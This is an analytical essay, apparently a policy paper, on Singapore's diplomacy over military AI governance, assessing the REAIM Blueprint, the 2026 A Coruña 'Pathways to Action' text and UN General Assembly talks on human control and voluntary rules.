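The nuclear provision probably wasn't why China refused to endorse the Blueprint, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests it was. The Blueprint bans nothing, and two months later the Chinese and American leaders publicly agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but Harjani thought the statement still carried weight. Beijing may have objected to some other point, or to the forum itself. Singapore could no longer take comfort, as it had in The Hague, in having both China and the United States among the endorsers.

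### Ng's case for early rules

Ng gave two speeches in Seoul on 10 September. At a luncheon he asked what governments would have done differently if they could repeat the last two decades of digitalisation. He said they would have spent more on narrowing the digital divide, and might have made companies bidding for contracts provide digital tools to the poor. They would also have required social media companies to build in protection against misinformation. By 2024 this had become very hard, because the companies had built their businesses on mass consumption with inadequate safeguards.

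Ng concluded from this that consensus and regulation work much better early in a technology's development. He thought this applied particularly to military AI, which was spreading fast and where failures could be catastrophic or even existential. He cited, as a rough measure of the speed, a forecast that the global market for graphics processors, the chips that run much of AI, would grow by more than 30% a year to over US$400 billion by 2030. He also conceded that agreement would be difficult, mainly because every country will want to get as much as it can out of AI to gain an edge over its rivals.

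The social media comparison supports early regulation better than it supports the Blueprint. Ng's examples of what governments should have done, such as setting contract conditions and requiring companies to install safeguards, are all binding. A government can impose such rules on a company, but nobody can impose them on another state, and the Blueprint is not binding. It is also doubtful that 2024 was very early. Singapore's command system had been recommending weapons since at least 2021, and Ukraine, one of the endorsers, was already fielding AI-enabled drones. A year later Zaqy Mohamad (2025), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, told another audience in Seoul that "innovation has outpaced governance".

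But Ng was right that delay makes bad choices harder to undo. An armed force that has bought a system, trained its people on it and written its procedures around it will be reluctant to start again. In UNIDIR's 2025 tabletop exercises, participants took a fictional military AI system from procurement to use. The exercises suggested that peacetime decisions on design, purchasing and testing often determine how well the system can be governed later. This is an argument for Singapore to act early at home, whether or not others do.

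At the ministerial roundtable, Ng said that Singapore's national AI strategy requires each sector to develop detailed governance frameworks, and that the defence sector already had its four principles. Other countries had similar plans, he said, but without a global consensus it would be hard for them to achieve their goals, "no matter how well meaning they may be". Ng announced that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint", and he encouraged everyone else to endorse it.

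If the Blueprint matches what Singapore already does, endorsing it changes little at home, and the benefit has to come from changes in other countries. Yet many of the other endorsers, like Singapore, had already done some of the work. Governments told UNIDIR that an existing national policy had made it easier to support the REAIM texts, while those without one cited the lack of a policy as a reason for holding back. Ng's claim that the Blueprint aligned with Singapore's approach was also a little generous, given what the Blueprint adds on human control and legal review.

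### What Ng left undefined

Ng said at the luncheon that the Blueprint would help ensure "appropriate human decision making at crisis points". He did not explain what made a decision appropriate or what counted as a crisis point. A crisis point could be a nuclear alert, a decision to fire, or the moment when an operator notices that the software has gone wrong.

The Blueprint's endorsers want human involvement throughout a system's development and use. Ng's phrase, which does not come from the Blueprint, is narrower on a plain reading. The difference matters because decision support software could do much of its harm through ordinary recommendations made outside a crisis.

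Governments disagree about how much human involvement is enough. In the 2024 consultations, some states argued that keeping a human in the loop may be neither feasible nor desirable in some cases, such as cyber defence. In the 2025 round, participants asked whether an action such as "pressing a button" could meaningfully count as involvement. Singapore could offer its own command software as a concrete case. Ng could have described what a commander must check before accepting a weapon the software recommends, and how much time the commander has to check it, without revealing much of military value.

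### Voluntary rules without China

Brekelmans acknowledged in Seoul that "we will never have the whole world on board" and called how to deal with states that do not comply a complicated dilemma. That dilemma is a problem for Ng's argument that well-meaning states needed a global consensus.

How much China's absence matters depends on the rule. An armed force that tests its systems thoroughly and trains its operators gets more dependable equipment whatever its rivals do. But requiring a human to approve each attack could slow it down against an opponent with no such requirement. The search for an edge, which Ng conceded, does the most damage to rules of this kind. A cautious government gets very little reassurance from a voluntary text that a major military power has not endorsed. China's endorsement would have added only a little more, because nobody checks compliance.

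There is some evidence that voluntary texts influence governments. Several states told UNIDIR in 2025 that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national strategies, and participants said that REAIM's work had contributed to legal reviews of weapons. African governments reported steady progress on their own strategies. However, these are the states' own accounts, and many African governments had also been waiting for the African Union's AI strategy, adopted in June 2024, so REAIM can explain only part of this progress.

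Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, called the Blueprint an "incremental step forward" and warned that many countries would not engage if the process went too fast. Harjani argued that a binding agreement may never come, so managing the risks may depend on whether summits like these can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour.

The day after the summit, a second Singaporean minister made a more modest case than Ng's. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Mr Heng Chee How*, Heng (2024) described REAIM as a platform for conversations that develop understanding and shape norms. He also mentioned two codes that Asian defence ministers had adopted, in 2017 and 2018, for unexpected encounters between warships and between military aircraft. Heng did not compare these codes with the Blueprint. They are also voluntary, but they give crews procedures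 to follow when they meet a foreign vessel or aircraft. The Blueprint has no comparable procedures for a commander whose software has misidentified a ship.

Early agreement therefore seems worth having for better testing and training and a shared vocabulary. It does much less to restrain rivals, at least until governments turn it into procedures as specific as those codes.

### Implementation after Seoul

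South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, called the Blueprint a collective achievement but emphasised that governments still had to turn its principles into concrete action, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024).

In an RSIS commentary of 16 January 2025, Harjani considered the Blueprint a step forward, especially on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. But he found no guidance on how to implement it and no institutional structure through which countries could commit resources. These gaps matter for legal reviews, for example, because only a few countries have the capacity to review new weapons. AI is also harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a physical object that can be counted.

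He proposed working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the five co-hosts, so that Singapore would share the burden with Kenya, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. He also proposed that endorsing countries pay to expand the mandate of the global commission on military AI that the Netherlands had set up after the first summit. He suggested making the regional consultations permanent, since they had given smaller and poorer countries a voice.

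Harjani's proposal has considerable merit. The US Political Declaration's working groups depended on Washington and stopped when its interest faded, so having five leaders would make the process less fragile. A group on legal review would also have helped Singapore, whose published principles omit the subject. Working groups could not, however, force anyone to comply.

There is no public sign that Singapore or any other co-host took up the idea. Governments that UNIDIR consulted in 2025 were still asking for a clear international contact point for REAIM and a way to preserve its institutional memory. The third summit's outcome document (REAIM, 2026) encourages each state to designate a national focal point but sets up no working groups led by co-hosts.

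The regional consultations had a second round in 2025 but did not become permanent. South Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific meeting in Seoul that May, and Kenya again co-hosted the African one. Singapore does not appear among the conveners or hosts.

Harjani thought Singapore was well placed to lead within ASEAN, and that its first task would be to persuade more members to endorse the Blueprint. Any such effort had no visible effect on support for the next text. The list of endorsing states from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes only two ASEAN members, Singapore and the Philippines.

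Singapore still remained active in the region by other means. In February 2025 MINDEF, RSIS and UNIDIR held a three-day workshop for officials from 16 countries on how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, a subject REAIM leaves to other forums (RSIS, *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). The same month, ASEAN's defence ministers committed to closer cooperation on AI in defence. Desmond Choo, a minister of state, said that this built on global conversations such as REAIM (Choo, *Keynote Address by Minister of State Mr Desmond Choo*, 2025). According to Zaqy Mohamad, the ministers' joint statement was their first on military AI. The statement probably comes closest to the regional leadership Harjani wanted, although neither speaker said that Singapore had initiated it.

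Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency has been working with industry and researchers on ways to verify and validate autonomous systems that use AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. The armed forces also opened an AI centre in 2024, and its head listed safe, reliable and robust AI among the centre's main concerns. Point 10 of the Blueprint covers this kind of testing, which Singapore can do without waiting for China or the other co-hosts.

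## The 2026 A Coruña summit and Singapore's case for UN talks

As well as taking part in REAIM, Singapore supported talks that every UN member could join, in its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. As a small state, it argued that multilateral institutions and laws are critical for the survival of all states, and of small ones in particular. It didn't explain why, but the reason is presumably that small states, unlike large ones, can't fall back on their own strength when others break the rules.

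The government expects AI to make attacks more precise and to give commanders a better view of their surroundings, which should reduce harm to civilians. It also sees a risk that, without adequate rules, AI will lead states to miscalculate or escalate a conflict. The expected benefit to civilians also depends on good target selection, because a precise weapon will still hit the wrong building if the software selects it.

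The government was "favourably disposed" to holding the talks in an open-ended working group, a UN body open to all member states, that would deal only with military AI. It wanted the group to hear from technologists, military planners, international lawyers and policy professionals, "amongst others". It had consulted almost the same professions on its own four principles. The phrase "amongst others" leaves room for civil society groups, but the government did not name them.

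Singapore has experience with this format. It chaired the UN's open-ended working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025, as Zaqy Mohamad told an audience in Seoul that September. Its members all accepted a final report and agreed to set up a permanent forum. That is a good result by UN standards, but it took almost five years, and military AI is changing fast.

### Votes at the UN

Five weeks after the 2024 Seoul summit, Singapore and 21 other states put forward a General Assembly draft on military AI, which became resolution 79/239. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands among the sponsors. The Philippines was the only other Southeast Asian country in the original group, though Indonesia was one of 43 states that added their names later. Singapore almost certainly voted for the resolution, since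 it sponsored the draft.

The follow-up, resolution 80/58, set up three days of talks in 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States had reversed its position and voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation objected that the resolution might lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance. Singapore was not among the five opponents and very probably voted yes, though only the full roll call would confirm that.

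The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to simple exchanges of information. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave people less time to think, causing escalation and civilian deaths. They did not agree on any measure, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones.

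States came closer to agreement on where to hold further talks. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), most wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Singapore's preference from the year before had therefore become common. Neither account makes clear whether Singapore spoke in Geneva.

The states have not yet got that far. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour, presumably including Singapore. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. That sounds looser than a working group, though much will depend on how the organisers run it.

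A month earlier, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan had gone further on AI in general, telling the UN that countries need common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons

Singapore prefers to leave the issue of lethal autonomous weapons to the UN expert group. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs hopes states will agree on the elements of "an instrument" to govern these weapons, and affirms that international humanitarian law applies to their use. The ministry does not call for a ban or say whether the instrument should be binding.

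A UN conference in November 2026 had a similarly open outcome. The 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left the instrument's legal status undecided.

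Two years looks slow given Singapore's own description of the problem. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, told the Security Council that such weapons were no longer just a prospect. Without naming a weapon or a war, he said that armed forces in current wars had so many targets to deal with that human fingers were often "not on the triggers".

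Balakrishnan was also worried about deterrence, which works by making an adversary fear the consequences of attacking. He said that for eighty years governments have assumed the adversary is a human who has inhibitions and instinctively values life. If leaders hand strategic decisions to AI, that assumption fails, and in the worst case the mutual fear that has discouraged nuclear war disappears too.

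He wanted the Security Council to host regular exchanges on the subject, and did not rule out a role for it in coordinating the response if an AI-related incident caused a misunderstanding between states. Such coordination would be useful in a crisis, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto Council action, and one of them might well be involved in the incident.

### The regional statement of 2025

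Singapore had also worked on the subject within ASEAN, whose defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in Penang in February 2025. The ministers committed to promoting accountable and responsible use of AI, and aimed to share information, best practices and lessons learnt.

All the ASEAN members supported the statement, though most have never endorsed a REAIM text. The ministers secured this agreement by asking for little. Judging by Singapore's summary, the statement includes nothing as specific as legal reviews, operator training or human control over the use of force.

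In Seoul that September, Zaqy Mohamad presented the statement as a clear signal of commitment. To explain the urgency, he said Russia had launched major strikes on Ukraine about once a month in 2022 and, with cheap "suicide" drones, was now doing so every eight days. He called for countries to set "rules of the road" together and said humans "must still own the consequences" of what AI does. That last point restates the "responsible" principle without requiring human approval beforehand.

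### The summit in A Coruña

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. On the final day, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The United States and China did not endorse the document. Horowitz and Kahn noted that both had sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

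More countries joined afterwards. The list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names, including Singapore but not Brunei, which had endorsed the Blueprint. The list is undated, so Singapore may have been one of the original 35 or may have joined later. Although Singapore had co-hosted the previous summit, no record has been found of when it joined, who represented it in A Coruña or what they said there.

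Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the low support. Some governments hesitated to sign anything jointly while relations between the United States and its European allies were so tense. UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government sees the case for restrictions but fears accepting limits that its adversaries do not.

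Horowitz and Kahn put more weight on the great powers, arguing that a government unsure of its future relations with the United States or China will find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose. This fits the timing but can't be the full explanation, since Japan, South Korea and most of the larger US allies in Europe signed. Afina's explanation is probably better for countries that dislike outside scrutiny of their armed forces.

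Singapore had reason to hesitate because it has a close defence relationship with the United States and usually keeps military details private, but it endorsed the A Coruña text. Of the four texts Singapore has supported, this was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

### What Pathways to Action adds

The endorsers wanted to put the principles of the first two summits into practice, and much of the new text reads like advice to defence ministries. REAIM recommends a "responsible by design" approach, which means considering responsible use from a system's earliest planning until its retirement. A ministry that follows this advice has to involve its lawyers and operators early, before changes become expensive.

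Several of the recommendations would change how a ministry buys and runs its systems. It should write testing requirements into its procurement process, so that suppliers must meet them before a sale. The tests should match the system's benefits and risks, and tie it to the uses for which it has passed. Operators and their superiors in the chain of command should have structured training and familiarisation before using a system in operations. The ministry should also consider a risk assessment before deployment, and update it as the system and its surroundings change.

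The endorsers want audit trails kept throughout a system's life, with a way to report incidents and learn from them. If a commander accepted a bad recommendation, investigators could use these records to try to establish what data the software had, what it displayed and how long the commander looked at it. The development records that Singapore's "robust" principle calls for would not contain that information.

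The text also encourages each state to name a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate between departments and with other countries. This is a modest request, but unlike most of the others, it would be easy for outsiders to check.

Point 12 may be the most relevant passage for Singapore. Under this point, AI decision support should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the right degree of human involvement depends on the setting, the system's function and the operator's fatigue. The passage applies directly to Singapore's command software, but it's flexible enough that Singapore could claim to comply without changing anything.

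The endorsers also warned that AI capabilities may advance faster than the tests and other evidence used to show that a system is reliable and secure. They mention artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence as possibilities. If they are right, a certificate issued at purchase could soon be out of date, and a ministry would have to keep testing its systems or stop using those it could no longer test properly. The text recommends continued risk assessment and research into how AI systems work internally, but it does not recommend that states withhold systems they cannot adequately test.

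Singapore's public language has moved in the same direction. In September 2025 Zaqy Mohamad said that "Technology is a tool". By July 2026 Singapore was warning that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right", according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026). It is harder to hold a user responsible for an actor than for a tool, so this change makes the "responsible" principle somewhat harder to apply.

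Pathways to Action omits the Blueprint's nuclear clause. No explanation is public, but a UN vote in late 2025 shows how divisive the subject had become. The General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. France and the United Kingdom voted against, and both later endorsed Pathways to Action. The drafters may have left out nuclear weapons to keep the support of such states.

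Pathways to Action is more detailed than the Blueprint, but its promises are no firmer. Its endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including states, companies and universities, to do all of this "as applicable", so a government that found the document too concrete was objecting to advice it could decline. In the Blueprint, the endorsers had at least committed themselves to further dialogue.

### Chan's case for coalitions

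On 31 May 2026, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, made a general case for groups like REAIM at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) compared international cooperation to a lattice. He said multilateral institutions are its pillars, because they provide legitimacy and include everyone. But new domains develop quickly, and countries "cannot be held hostage by the lowest common denominator". He argued that coalitions of the "able and willing" should therefore be the connecting beams, testing ideas and finding a path where no rules exist yet.

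Chan gave military AI as an example, saying that no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapon and that Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene global discussions. He did not mention A Coruña. He spent longer on new voluntary principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, which Singapore had launched the day before with a group of 17 countries. Singapore led the drafting of those principles and invited others to join, a more active role than any it has visibly taken in REAIM since 2024.

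Chan was also more cautious about timing than his predecessor, Ng, who argued in 2024 that rules work much better early in a technology's life. Chan described a "Regulation Paradox", in which rules made too early may stifle innovation and rules made too late face norms that are hard to reverse. He did not say which danger is greater for military AI.

Chan, however, went further than Ng on human control. At a Straits Times forum on 24 June, he said that AI could speed up making sense of information, identifying targets and choosing weapons for them. But he said people must remain part of every military operation, the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) reported two days later. He also warned against trusting the technology too much and handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands.

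Ng had spoken only of human decisions "at crisis points". Chan's statement also covers routine operations, and the tasks he named are ones that Singapore's command software helps with. But being part of an operation could mean approving each strike or only watching a screen. Chan was also answering questions from 25 members of the public, and a remark made there is weaker evidence of policy than a fifth principle would be.

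### Coalitions and a UN forum

Singapore wants both a UN working group and coalitions that act before every country joins. The two work well together in cybersecurity, where UN members agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour and a centre in Singapore is now leading efforts to implement them across ASEAN. In military AI, by contrast, REAIM came first, without Russia, and the UN is only now deciding how to take up the subject.

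That order made it easy for Russia, which was excluded, to object. In Geneva it called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else, though it might well have resisted binding rules anyway. Russia said it would accept a UN dialogue only by consensus and with all the big powers taking part. The United States refuses to attend, so that condition could block the talks.

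No single forum currently suits all three major military powers. The United States rejects a UN role in governing AI but has not rejected REAIM in the same way. China supports a new UN process but has not endorsed a REAIM text since 2023. Russia attends the UN talks but has no invitation to REAIM. A state that chose only one forum would lose contact with at least one of these powers. A small country that wants to talk to everyone therefore has a practical reason to stay in both.

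Horowitz and Kahn argue that the middle powers that created REAIM should continue it without worrying much about how far the United States and China take part. They see it as a way to connect UN diplomats, who tend to concentrate on restrictions, with armed forces, which mainly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively. They think it would be a mistake to wait for American policy to settle, because armed forces are adopting AI now.

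This argument is persuasive for testing, training and legal reviews. Singapore and the Netherlands, for example, don't need other states' agreement to compare how they train operators. The argument is much less persuasive for a rule such as human approval of every attack, because the states whose restraint matters most would not be taking part.

An all-member forum at least includes more of those states, but it pushes agreements back toward terms that every state can accept. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia because each could block any outcome it disliked. Singapore has not said publicly which voting rule it wants. Under consensus, a working group would probably produce something closer to the ASEAN ministers' statement than to Pathways to Action. With majority voting it could go further, but the major powers could ignore the result.

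Running both the UN group and REAIM also takes staff. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", since states of every size already struggle to keep up with UN groups on cyber, outer space and biological weapons. This matters more for small foreign ministries. Dividing the work would help. The UN group could take the few subjects that rival states need to discuss together, such as crisis communication and the reporting of accidents, and REAIM could take the technical ones.

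Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, the organisers will need to show what the summits add to a UN process, and could do so by giving countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. Few of those companies' engineers will attend a UN working group, so REAIM could provide this access better than the UN.
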